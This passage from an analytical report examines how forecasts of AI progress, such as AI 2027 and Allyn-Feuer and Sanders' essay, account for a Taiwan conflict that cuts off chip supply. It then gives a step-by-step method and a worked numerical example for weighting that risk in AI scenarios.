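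The compute figures in *AI 2027* are open to the same complaint. In the story, China's AI compute doubles in about a year, "in line with the global production trend", and most of that production takes place in Taiwan. A reader commenting on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked the team to revise its compute forecast to allow for China cutting off the American supply. The reader worried that if the two countries were equally matched, and one found that its AI had dangerous goals, it couldn't slow down to fix the problem without falling behind.

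There are good reasons to leave war out of a model of AI progress. Such a model has the narrower purpose of estimating when AI would reach a milestone if nothing outside the field interrupted it. People who study AI have no special knowledge of Chinese politics, and when a forecast mixes the two subjects, it is hard to see which one caused a change. Readers can also apply their own estimate of the war risk to a peacetime forecast more easily than they can remove someone else's from a combined forecast.

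The Taiwan post accepts that such models are "perfectly reasonable", but argues that forecasters who leave out shocks like a war should say so, and should ideally estimate the chance of one if it is significant. The post cites Manifold's estimates at the time, which were 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030. The author thought the 22% was a bit high and had bet against it.

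Meeting that request takes a forecaster very little effort, and an example shows when it matters. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of AGI by some date in peacetime, and a war would cut that to 30%. If the chance of a war before the date is 10%, the overall forecast is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30, or 57%. If the chance of a war is 30%, the forecast falls to 51%. Few people would change their plans over a drop of 3 points from the peacetime forecast, but a drop of 9 points is as large as many of the disagreements between AI forecasters.

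The post also argues that the omission became more serious as AI forecasts moved later. When many people expected AI to begin rapidly improving itself in about 2027, little time remained for an unrelated war to start first. By the time of the post, some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had median dates in the 2030s for AI far beyond human ability. The author adds that anyone confident of an earlier date should give the argument less weight. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) has since moved the group's dates much closer, so the argument now applies less to its own forecasts.

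The update also forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "barring" a substantial deliberate slowdown. A similar exception for war, with a probability attached, would give readers the information requested in the post.

Adding a war to a model also requires an estimate of the war's effect, and published estimates disagree widely. The post cites one report that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world microprocessor production is expected to fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The author would like new forecasts of AI progress that assume a war, and notes that the existing discussions are more than two years old.

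One reader of *AI 2027* tried to build a small model of this kind in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* A short program tracks the compute and research progress of an American and a Chinese company month by month. When China invades, the American company merges with its rivals, which multiplies its compute by 2.5, and the program divides the company's production of new compute by a chosen factor. Monthly progress is the square root of compute, so a company that loses half its compute still makes 71% as much progress.

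In one run of the program, China steals the leading American model and invades in March 2026, and the period of American leadership shrinks to three months. The program takes the invasion date as given, so it can't produce a forecast by itself. A forecaster would have to run it for every plausible date and for no invasion, then weight each result by its probability.

### Stories without a probability

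*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that repeatedly mentions Taiwan but does not estimate the risk of a conflict there. In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. In mid-2026, some members of China's Communist Party discuss a blockade or an invasion to neutralize the West's advantage in chips. Beijing instead focuses on stealing OpenBrain's best model and succeeds in February 2027. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

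In *AI 2027*, China has only 10% of the world's compute by August 2027, compared with 70% for all American companies combined. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, while doves suggest another attempt at theft. These passages don't give a probability for a blockade or an invasion.

The omission is more noticeable because Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The format is a more likely reason for it than a lack of forecasting skill, since one of them, Eli Lifland, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A best-guess story follows the most likely course of events at each step, so it will normally leave out an invasion with a 10% chance. The peace in August 2027 therefore doesn't show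 whether the team thought the risk was 2% or 20%.

One reader objected that China should act much sooner if it believed the scenario, since only a blockade could close the gap in chips within a few years. China's alternative in the scenario is to steal the American model, which is cheaper and less dangerous than a blockade but does not narrow the gap in chips.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five possible futures, and Taiwan is central to the one about an arms race between the United States and China. In that scenario, China's leaders fear that the United States will build superhuman AI before 2029 and gain a permanent military advantage. In July 2028, China's president proposes that both countries pause military AI and links the offer to Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. Washington refuses because neither side could check that the other was complying.

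The arms-race story then has two endings:

- Chinese troops land in Taiwan a month later. Explosions destroy TSMC's plants, and each country strikes data centers on the other's territory.
- Chinese ships surround the island, and the United States issues a 72-hour ultimatum. After a nuclear standoff, both countries agree to pause some military AI programs, and Washington gives up further restrictions on exports of AI hardware.

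These endings have very different effects on AI, but Özcan and colleagues don't estimate how likely either is. Their employer, the Centre for Future Generations, calls the scenarios "not predictive". Its explanation of how it constructed them shows why a Taiwan conflict plays such a limited part.

The team began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI, including a disruption of the hardware supply through an invasion, blockade or full quarantine of Taiwan. They chose nine core factors, treated each as a yes-or-no variable, and considered all 512 (2⁹) combinations. They discarded the implausible combinations and grouped the rest into about ten typical futures.

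Taiwan was not among the nine switches. The team classified a disruption there as an "upstream" cause because it would affect AI through other factors, by slowing the growth of compute and making an arms race more likely. Leaving it out kept the number of combinations manageable, since a tenth switch would have doubled it to 1,024. But the method therefore never combined the loss of Taiwan's chips with each of the other futures, so it doesn't help someone who expects slow AI progress and thinks China might invade for its own political reasons.

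*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* keeps the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but changes the politics. A trade war leads to a second Great Depression, and by early 2026 the United States gets few chips from Taiwan. China invades late that year, a year or two earlier than it had planned, partly because it is short of compute. TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to keep it out of Chinese hands, and replacements will take more than four years to build. By the end of 2027, AI progress is very slow.

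The author presents this future as a "semi-plausible" alternative, not the most likely one. By December 5, 2026, neither the depression nor the invasion had happened. The story is also a poor guide to how a war alone would affect AI, because it combines the war with a collapse in investment and a US limit on the share of chips OpenBrain may use.

The scenario was written to show how a war might prevent superhuman AI this decade, but even here the war comes almost too late to do so. AI keeps improving for months after the invasion because companies still have the chips they installed before it. In early 2027, DeepCent uses most of its servers for over 90 days to train a model somewhat better than its best human researcher. Progress slows only when the existing chips can't support a much larger model.

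| Story | China's main motive | When China acts | What happens to TSMC's plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | The American lead in compute | Discussed, but no attack by August 2027 | Still running in August 2027 |
| Özcan and colleagues, landing | Fear of American superhuman AI | August 2028 | Destroyed |
| Özcan and colleagues, encirclement | The same | August 2028 | No attack on them |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | An old plan, hastened by a shortage of compute | Late 2026 | Engineers destroy them |

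AI is at least part of China's motive in every scenario in the table. The Taiwan post describes this as a common blind spot, and mentions another scenario in which China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, and only in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. But the evidence on timing in the earlier sections concerns Taiwan's elections, Xi's age, the purges and American support for the island, none of which depends on AI. A forecaster who relied on these scenarios to judge the risk would miss most of the ways a war could start.

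Role-playing exercises include a judgment of likelihood, but the players rarely see a number. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a session of the game Intelligence Rising in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024) conclude from the same game that unexpected crises can dramatically change the course of AI. The moderator's odds depend on what the players have just done, so they can't serve as a general estimate.

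Verbal ratings have the weakness already seen in expert surveys. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* rates AI-related war as high in severity and "moderate" in plausibility. Its example is a "60 Second War" that grows out of tensions over Taiwan and AGI.

### An explicit war factor

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the most complete public calculation. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, wrote it for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The question was whether AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less would exist by 2043. They took "human cost" to mean under $25 an hour and included physical work, which requires robots.

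They divided the outcome into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, given that the earlier ones succeed:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| The cost of running it falls below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
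| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the factors gives 0.4%. A derailment is an outside event, such as a war, that delays the milestone past the deadline. The war factor is the 70% chance that war does not cause such a delay.

For their estimate, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected every numerical forecast of a major war they could find, and gave the most attention to three kinds of evidence about Taiwan. The first and last of the fifteen-year figures below are theirs. The middle one was calculated for this report by extending the Metaculus forecast at a constant yearly risk.

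| Evidence | Event | Original figure | Over fifteen years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six superforecasters, July 2021 | China–Taiwan conflict with at least 100 deaths | 14% in five years | 36% |
| 264 Metaculus forecasters, May 2023 | Invasion | 40% by 2035 | 48% |
| Three polls of international relations scholars | Use of force | About 8% in one year | 71% |

They extended the superforecasters' 14% by assuming a constant yearly risk, and considered the resulting 36% to be in "decent agreement" with Metaculus's 40%. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the 40% covers less than twelve years and so implies a yearly risk of 4.3%, compared with 3% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure should have been the higher of the two, because they were considering a broader event. A naval battle that killed 100 sailors would count even if no Chinese soldier landed.

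The 71% comes from treating shares of scholars as probabilities. In the three polls, between 6% and 11% of respondents expected China to use force within a year, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the geometric average, 8%, as a rough yearly chance. They said this was only one possible reading. But their summary gives a range of "36%–71%", although no forecaster had given a number close to 71%.

They also looked for reasons to doubt the forecasts. One was that investors still valued TSMC at about 13 times its yearly earnings, which seems high for a company that might soon lose its factories. But they recognized that this was weak evidence, because investors who would pay 26 times earnings for a completely safe TSMC would still pay 13 if they saw a 50% chance of losing everything.

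The two authors next relied on their own judgment. Because they had lived through decades of relative peace, they leaned toward about a 30% chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan and a 10% chance of a global war. They then raised their estimate because progress toward AGI might give America's rivals a reason to attack before it was too late, and settled on a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042.

The essay describes this adjustment as substantial, but its size depends on how much the two wars overlap. If a Taiwan war and a global war were independent, the chance of at least one before the adjustment would be 1 − (0.70 × 0.90), or 37%, and AI would add only 3 points. If every global war began over Taiwan, that chance would be 30% and AI would add 10 points. The essay notes that the scenarios may overlap "substantially" but gives no combined figure before the adjustment, so a reader who rejects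 the idea that AI provokes war can't tell how much to subtract.

Finally, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 75% chance that a severe war would delay transformative AGI beyond 2042. They listed about a dozen ways in which Taiwan's chips might stop reaching American companies. Engineers might sabotage the plants or refuse to work, suppliers might disable the software remotely, or China might keep the plants running and take the output for itself. The remaining 25% covers limited wars, and wars that begin when the technology is nearly finished. The war factor follows from the two estimates:

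1 − (0.40 × 0.75) = 0.70

This factor depends as much on the deadline as on the danger of war. For the year 2100, the same paper puts the chance of avoiding derailment by war at 90%, because the world would have decades to rebuild its factories. It also advises readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment risks substantially, since there would be less time for a war to start before AGI arrives. For example, at the superforecasters' rate, the risk of war over five years is 14%. If a war had a 75% chance of delaying AGI, the factor would be about 90% instead of 70%.

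The five years covered by the superforecasters' estimate ended in July 2026 without such a conflict, which is very weak evidence against a 14% forecast. But anyone who reuses the fifteen-year figure should exclude the years that have already passed.

### What the critics found

The most useful criticism came from a reader in a forum discussion of the essay, who put little weight on the analysis because it divided one outcome into many steps and multiplied their probabilities. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying modest-looking probabilities for ten steps almost always gives a tiny product, especially if success at one step makes the others more likely and the author doesn't fully allow for that.

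The reader's first example was the war factor. It comes after the step where chip production grows massively, so it should describe a world where that growth has already happened. The reader argued that Taiwan would probably matter much less in that world. The authors called this "a great criticism" and conceded that today's concentration of production might have influenced them too much.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a severe war stays at 40%, but the chance that such a war delays AI falls from 75% to 35% because of new plants elsewhere. The war factor is then 1 − (0.40 × 0.35), or 86%.

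The criticism is convincing for 2043 but less so for the next few years. Chip production can grow enormously without moving out of Taiwan, and most of TSMC's advanced manufacturing will probably still be there in 2029. A forecaster has to condition on where the new plants are as well as how many there are. If most of them are in Taiwan, growth increases the production that a war could stop.

The reader's second criticism of the war estimate was that the essay treated the ten steps as a sequence in two incompatible ways. The essay gave the technical steps only about a 1% chance of success by 2043, so if they did succeed, they would probably do so just before the deadline. A war that had to come after them would then have a year or two, rather than twenty, in which to cause a delay. At a yearly risk of 3%, the chance of war over two years is about 6%.

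The authors replied that the technical steps need not come first, because they were estimating the chance that a war would derail progress otherwise on course. On that reading, a war in 2026 counts, and it is legitimate to include the full twenty years of risk. But the essay also put the risk of war higher because rivals would react to AGI or its imminent arrival, and on its own timeline that reaction could hardly begin in 2026.

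The authors answered that AGI would probably exist for some time before it became cheap enough to transform the economy. That supports a higher risk of war in the later years, but not in all twenty. Separate estimates for each year, starting low and rising once AGI seemed close, would have avoided the confusion.

The reader also pointed out that the essay included events that would slow AI down but left out those that would speed it up. For example, an international race might bring in far more money, AGI too expensive for ordinary work might still make crucial scientific discoveries, or rapid economic growth might increase investment. The reader gave each of the three a 5% chance of putting the world back on course for AGI by 2043. The chance of at least one doing so is then 1 − 0.95³, or 14%.

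The new total combines the worlds that weren't on course but had such an acceleration with those that were on course and avoided derailment:

0.99 × 14% + 0.01 × 38% = about 14%

That is more than 30 times the original 0.4%. The reader acknowledged that the 5% figures might be too high, because a world decades behind schedule would be hard to rescue. But even 1% for each event gives a total of about 3%, eight times the original. The authors agreed that they had not explicitly assigned these events a probability and that doing so would be "very reasonable".

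This criticism also applies to using the war factor alone. A forecaster who starts with a peacetime trend and then subtracts for war, regulation and depressions will be biased toward late dates unless the trend already includes favorable surprises. A war might speed up AI progress if governments responded by spending much more on AI, but the loss of Taiwan's chips would probably outweigh that effect for several years.

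### How AI progress overtook the headline

The estimate of under 1% is now only of historical interest. AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at almost all tasks before 2028.

The essay's definition also required low costs and capable robots, so such AI would not meet it automatically. But even with a 35% chance of such AI, a total probability below 1% would require the chance of meeting the remaining conditions in the following 15 years to be below 2.9% (0.01/0.35). It is very hard to see why cheap computing and good robots would be that unlikely once AI could do the research.

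The war factor contributed little to the mistake. Setting it to 100% would have raised the total only from 0.40% to 0.57%. Most of the error came from the technical steps, above all the 16% for the cost of running AI. The forum reader had suggested that better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computing and better robots were all part of one trend. Progress since then supports that view for the first three.

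The headline's failure is therefore weak evidence against the 40% and 75% figures. Those figures have their own problems, but readers can replace them without accepting the rest of the essay. Few other AI forecasts allow this, because most don't state a war estimate.

### An estimate of catastrophe instead of delay

In a 2025 analysis edited by Lily Ottinger, Joel McGuire estimated that an invasion of Taiwan would add about 1.5 percentage points to the risk that a catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Nuclear war accounts for 0.9 points of the increase, and AI and biological risks for the other 0.6. Superforecasters put the total risk at about 9% and specialists at 20%, so the invasion would account for 17% of the total by the first estimate and 8% by the second.

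The nuclear part starts with McGuire's estimate of a 25–37% chance of an invasion within ten years. He then estimated a 50% chance that the United States would intervene and a 5% chance that its intervention would lead to nuclear war. An invasion risk of 36%, near the top of his range, gives a 0.9% chance of nuclear war (0.36 × 0.50 × 0.05).

The AI and biological part concerns cooperation between the United States and China. McGuire started with a combined risk of 10%, including 7 percentage points from AI. He assumed that people could remove 40% of the combined risk, that three-quarters of this reduction required international coordination, and that 65% of the coordinated part depended on the two countries working together. About 2 points of risk reduction therefore depended on their cooperation. He expected an invasion to reduce the prospects for cooperation by a third, which adds roughly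 0.64 points of risk.

The two parts seem to measure different things. The nuclear figure already includes the 36% chance that China invades, while the other figure, 0.64 points, assumes it does. Multiplying the 0.64 by 36% gives 0.23 points, for a total of about 1.1. If both parts assume an invasion, the nuclear part rises to 2.5 points and the total to about 3.1. The published 1.5 lies between the overall estimate and the conditional one, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply it by the chance of an invasion again.

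Several readers raised the larger objection that the estimate omits the effect on the chip supply. One of them thought this effect would probably outweigh everything else in the analysis, and its direction is uncertain. If an invasion destroyed Taiwan's fabs, AI progress might slow by a couple of years, giving researchers more time to make advanced systems safe. If a two-year delay reduced McGuire's 7% AI risk by just a tenth, it would remove 0.7 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.64 he adds for lost cooperation.

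The effect could also be the opposite. China might have a larger share of the world's advanced chips once the industry had recovered, and a closer race would make both countries less willing to slow down for safety. The readers who made the objection didn't quantify either effect.

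## Setting a weight for a Taiwan conflict, step by step

A forecaster can turn the evidence on Taiwan into a scenario weight in eight steps. The weight depends at least as much on when the forecaster expects advanced AI to arrive as on the risk of conflict in the Taiwan Strait.

1. Name the event by its effect on the supply of AI chips.
2. Take the deadline from the AI scenario.
3. Combine only those estimates that ask the same question.
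4. Convert them to a yearly risk.
5. Let the risk vary from year to year.
6. Adjust the risk if AI progress makes a conflict more or less likely.
7. Express the effect on AI as a range of delays.
8. Report a range for the weight, and say what would change it.

### Naming the event and choosing the deadline

Someone forecasting AI needs the probability of losing chips, so they should define the event by that loss. One workable definition is a Chinese quarantine, blockade or invasion that deprives the world of at least one month of its normal output of new AI chips. By the earlier estimates, a typical blockade (5.4 months of lost output) and an invasion (33.6 months) easily qualify. The seizure of Kinmen doesn't, and a full quarantine, which averages 0.6 months of lost output, qualifies only if it is unusually severe.

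This definition avoids arguments about whether Beijing's "law enforcement operation" is really a blockade. But no platform asks the question in this form, so the forecaster has to work from similar questions. Someone who needs a number quickly could use "invasion of the main island" instead and copy a published figure, but would then have to estimate blockades separately.

The deadline depends on what the forecast is for. If the question is when AI will reach some milestone, the deadline is the date AI would reach it in peacetime, because a later blockade can't delay it. If the scenario describes the whole period to 2035, the deadline is 2035 even if the milestone comes in 2028, because a war in 2030 would still limit how many copies of the new AI companies could run. The calculations below use the peacetime milestone date.

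### Why AI dates govern the weight

At a yearly risk of about 3%, the chance that a conflict comes before an AI milestone is 3% if the milestone is one year away, 14% if it is five years away and 36% if it is fifteen. The table also shows the results for half and double that yearly risk.

| Time to the AI milestone | Yearly risk 1.5% | Yearly risk about 3% | Yearly risk 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
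| 2 years | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 5 years | 7% | 14% | 27% |
| 10 years | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 15 years | 20% | 36% | 60% |

Using the high risk estimate instead of the low one multiplies the weight by three or four. Moving the AI milestone from one year away to fifteen multiplies it by ten or more. Two people who agree about the risk of a Taiwan conflict can therefore give it very different weights because they disagree about when the milestone will arrive.

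On November 10, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts a long way, to the dates mentioned earlier. The forecasts now put a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace the best human researchers, probably in 2027, and the chance of AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

The main reason for the change was a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November.

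They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive. The table shows the chance of a conflict before some of those dates, and before the dates in two slower forecasts, assuming a 3% chance per year from early December 2026.

| Forecast | Date | Chance that a conflict comes first |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures model, limited to runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 | 0.6% |
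| Recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 | 2% |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 | 3% |
| Trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast in August 2026 | Even odds before 2029 | 6% |
| Survey of 2,778 AI experts in 2023 | Even odds by 2047 | 46% |

The survey, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), asked about a harder milestone, AI that outperforms people at nearly all tasks. But most of the gap between 3% and 46% exists because the experts expected much slower progress in 2023, and recent progress has exceeded those expectations.

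Some well-informed people expect the milestone later than the AI Futures Project does. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, though, he would be surprised if there weren't something close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 2030.

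The most detailed objections are in Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, a figure he and others had used to explain the acceleration. A sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest models rather than return to an older one, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

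Tadepalli also argues that automating AI research may not lead quickly to AI that beats experts in every field, because data from other fields could be slow to collect. If so, Taiwan's chips would still matter for years after a superhuman AI researcher arrived. He also thinks that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as help from AI does. In that case, progress depends more on new chips, and losing them would cause a longer delay.

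Late dates also call for caution. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

The AI forecasters have the opposite weakness. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's well-known forecast *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that its technical predictions held up while its political and geopolitical ones mostly didn't. Few people have a good record on both AI and geopolitics, so it makes sense to take the AI dates from people who have forecast AI well and the risk of conflict from people who have forecast geopolitics well.

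### Combining estimates and setting a yearly risk

The next step is to sort the published numbers by the event they describe. Metaculus's and Manifold's invasion forecasts can go into one average, but Polymarket's price can't, because it also covers Kinmen.

A forecast of a different event can still limit the estimate for a serious chip loss. An invasion of the main island would almost certainly stop chip output for a month, so people who put the yearly risk of an invasion at 5% should put the risk of a serious chip loss at 5% or more. RAND's forecasters put the yearly risk of an invasion, blockade or attack on the main island at 2%, so their estimate for a serious chip loss should be near or below 2%, unless they expected the coast guard to cause one alone.

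The 5% comes from Metaculus's forecast for the period before 2028. RAND's 2% and Metaculus's 5% give a reasonable starting range, with a geometric average of 3.2% (the square root of 5 × 2). A geometric average suits numbers that differ by a multiple, since an ordinary average gives more influence to the higher one. Past border changes suggest 1–2% a year, so 3% already includes an allowance for China's military growth.

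Manifold's 11% is far outside this range. Its traders were using play money and forecasting several years ahead, so the example below gives their figure little weight. Using it instead would give a 44% chance of conflict within five years.

The risk should also vary by year. China's purges and Taiwan's January 2028 election are reasons to expect less danger in 2027 than afterward. The example therefore uses 2% for 2027 and 3% for each later year, which gives 13% over five years and 36% over fifteen. Using a lower rate for 2027 makes little difference to the long forecasts, but it cuts the weight by a third for anyone who expects the milestone at the end of 2027.

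### Does AI progress change the risk?

So far, the calculation assumes that the risk of a conflict over Taiwan is unrelated to the speed of AI progress. This assumption would be wrong if rapid American progress gave China a reason to attack.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that competition over AI could give China a reason to attack Taiwan. Because US export controls have cut China off from Taiwan's best chips, it has less to lose if the plants stop. If Beijing believed that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, seizing Taiwan would both achieve unification and slow American AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. An attack would slow American AI less once the United States had that independence,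 which gives Beijing a reason to act sooner.

But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also say that politics will remain the most important factor in China's decision. Beijing may think the talk of AGI is exaggerated, and it seems more interested in using AI in areas such as robotics. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If China's leaders don't expect a decisive American breakthrough, they have no reason to start a war to prevent one.

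The opposing view is that China's own dependence on Taiwanese chips restrains it, the "silicon shield" effect. Defense Priorities considers this a weak deterrent, since Beijing may accept enormous economic costs if it thinks it would otherwise lose the chance of reunification. That argument also weakens the case for an AI-driven attack, because a government willing to accept such costs for unification is probably not basing its decision on chips.

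#### Research on preventive attacks

A country makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr notes that great powers afraid of being subjugated have sometimes started such wars. For Taiwan, the questions are how often fear of AI would be strong enough to cause a preventive war, and whether China would respond to that fear by acting against Taiwan.

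In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways AGI might lead to a preventive war and judged the probability to be low in absolute terms. They also thought a country was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If the United States is ahead, it would therefore be the more likely attacker, and its target would be Chinese AI projects. This is a reason not to raise the estimated risk of a Chinese attack on Taiwan by much.

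In a later version of the research, summarized by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, four factors affect the risk: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first.

An attack on Taiwan does badly on the second and third of these when AGI is close. American companies would keep the chips they had already installed, so closing TSMC's plants would do little to stop a breakthrough expected within months. Cyberattacks on data centers would be faster and cheaper. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race to AGI using game theory and finds that China and the United States end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation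 would bring both more growth. The case for attacking Taiwan is stronger if Beijing expects the decisive breakthrough in three to five years, because the loss of chips would then have time to affect the outcome.

Estimates of the overall danger differ enormously. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Burdette and his colleagues at the low extreme and *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his colleagues, at the high one. War games don't resolve the disagreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites one in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to military conflict. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, how seriously players took destabilizing options depended on how large an advantage they expected from reaching AGI first. These games are evidence that leaders' beliefs matter, but they can't show how common those beliefs are in Beijing.

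#### Putting a number on the adjustment

Patell and Guest list three things a rival government might doubt: that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. A forecaster can estimate the chance that China's leaders believe each claim, given that they believe the ones before it. Invented figures of 50%, 40% and 50% give a 10% chance that they believe all three in a given year. If the chance that they would then blockade or invade Taiwan that year is 10%, AI adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk.

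That extra point belongs mainly in the scenarios where AI advances quickly. Published forecasts of conflict presumably already include some allowance for AI, so raising the risk in fast scenarios means lowering it in the others. Otherwise the forecaster has changed the overall estimate without meaning to. If the overall risk for 2027 is 2% and a fast AI scenario has a weight of 35%, a risk of 3% in that scenario requires about 1.5% in the rest:

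0.35 × 3% + 0.65 × 1.5% ≈ 2%

Doubling the risk in the fast scenario is fairly generous, because an attack on Taiwan would do little to stop AI that is nearly finished. The doubling also makes little difference to the final weight, because a fast scenario leaves only a year for the conflict to begin.

The timing of the extra risk is also uncertain. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the danger is greatest in the ambiguous period before AGI or during the race itself. If it is the ambiguous period, the risk should be higher over several years in the slower scenarios too. AI could also reduce the danger, since Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might help countries monitor arms agreements and make binding commitments.

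### From lost chips to a range of delays

The simplest way to include a conflict is to ask only whether it delays AI past a deadline, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. A three-month delay that pushes AI just past the deadline then counts the same as a ten-year delay. A range of delays is more useful because readers can apply it to any forecast of when AI will arrive.

For a rough estimate of the delay, suppose AI progress continues at half speed while no new chips arrive, because researchers keep improving the software and use the chips they have. A six-month stop in chip production would then delay progress by three months, and a four-year stop would delay it by two years. But if AI were only three months of normal progress from a given milestone when the war began, reaching it at half speed would take six months. The delay would then be three months at most, however long the plants stayed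 shut.

This calculation understates the uncertainty, because a war could also cut investment in AI or lead governments to increase it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* raises the possibility that leaders would recognize the importance of AGI only during the war and then attack fabs and data centers.

The table gives an illustrative range for a conflict that begins several years before the milestone.

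| Delay to the milestone | After a quarantine or blockade | After an invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Less than six months | 80% | 20% |
| Six months to a year | 15% | 10% |
| One to two years | 4% | 45% |
| More than two years | 1% | 25% |

### A worked example

The example asks whether a conflict will cost the world at least a month of AI chip output before AI becomes better than top experts at virtually all tasks. All the inputs are illustrative. There are three AI scenarios, named for when AI would reach the milestone in peacetime:

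- **Fast**, at the end of 2027, with a weight of 35%. This is the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range.
- **Middle**, at the end of 2031, with a weight of 45%.
- **Slow**, at the end of 2041, with a weight of 20%.

In the central estimate, the risk for 2027 is 3% in the fast scenario and 1.5% in the other two. The risk for each later year is 3%. The low estimate halves these figures and the high one doubles them. Quarantines and blockades make up 60% of the conflicts and invasions make up 40%, the same 1.5-to-1 ratio that the earlier comparison used for blockades and invasions. A blockade that ends in a landing counts only as an invasion.

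In the middle scenario, for example, the chance of reaching the end of 2031 without a conflict is 0.985 × 0.97⁴, or 87.2%, which leaves a 12.8% chance of one. Multiplying that by the scenario's weight of 45% gives 5.8%, of which 3.5 points are for a quarantine or blockade and 2.3 for an invasion. The same steps give the rest of the table. A few entries differ from normal rounding by up to 0.1 points so that each column adds up to 100%.

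| AI scenario | Conflict before the milestone | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | None | 34.5% | 34.0% | 32.9% |
| Fast | Quarantine or blockade | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Fast | Invasion | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Middle | None | 42.0% | 39.2% | 34.0% |
| Middle | Quarantine or blockade | 1.8% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Middle | Invasion | 1.2% | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| Slow | None | 16.1% | 12.8% | 8.2% |
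| Slow | Quarantine or blockade | 2.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% |
| Slow | Invasion | 1.6% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| **All** | **Any conflict** | **7.4%** | **14.0%** | **24.9%** |

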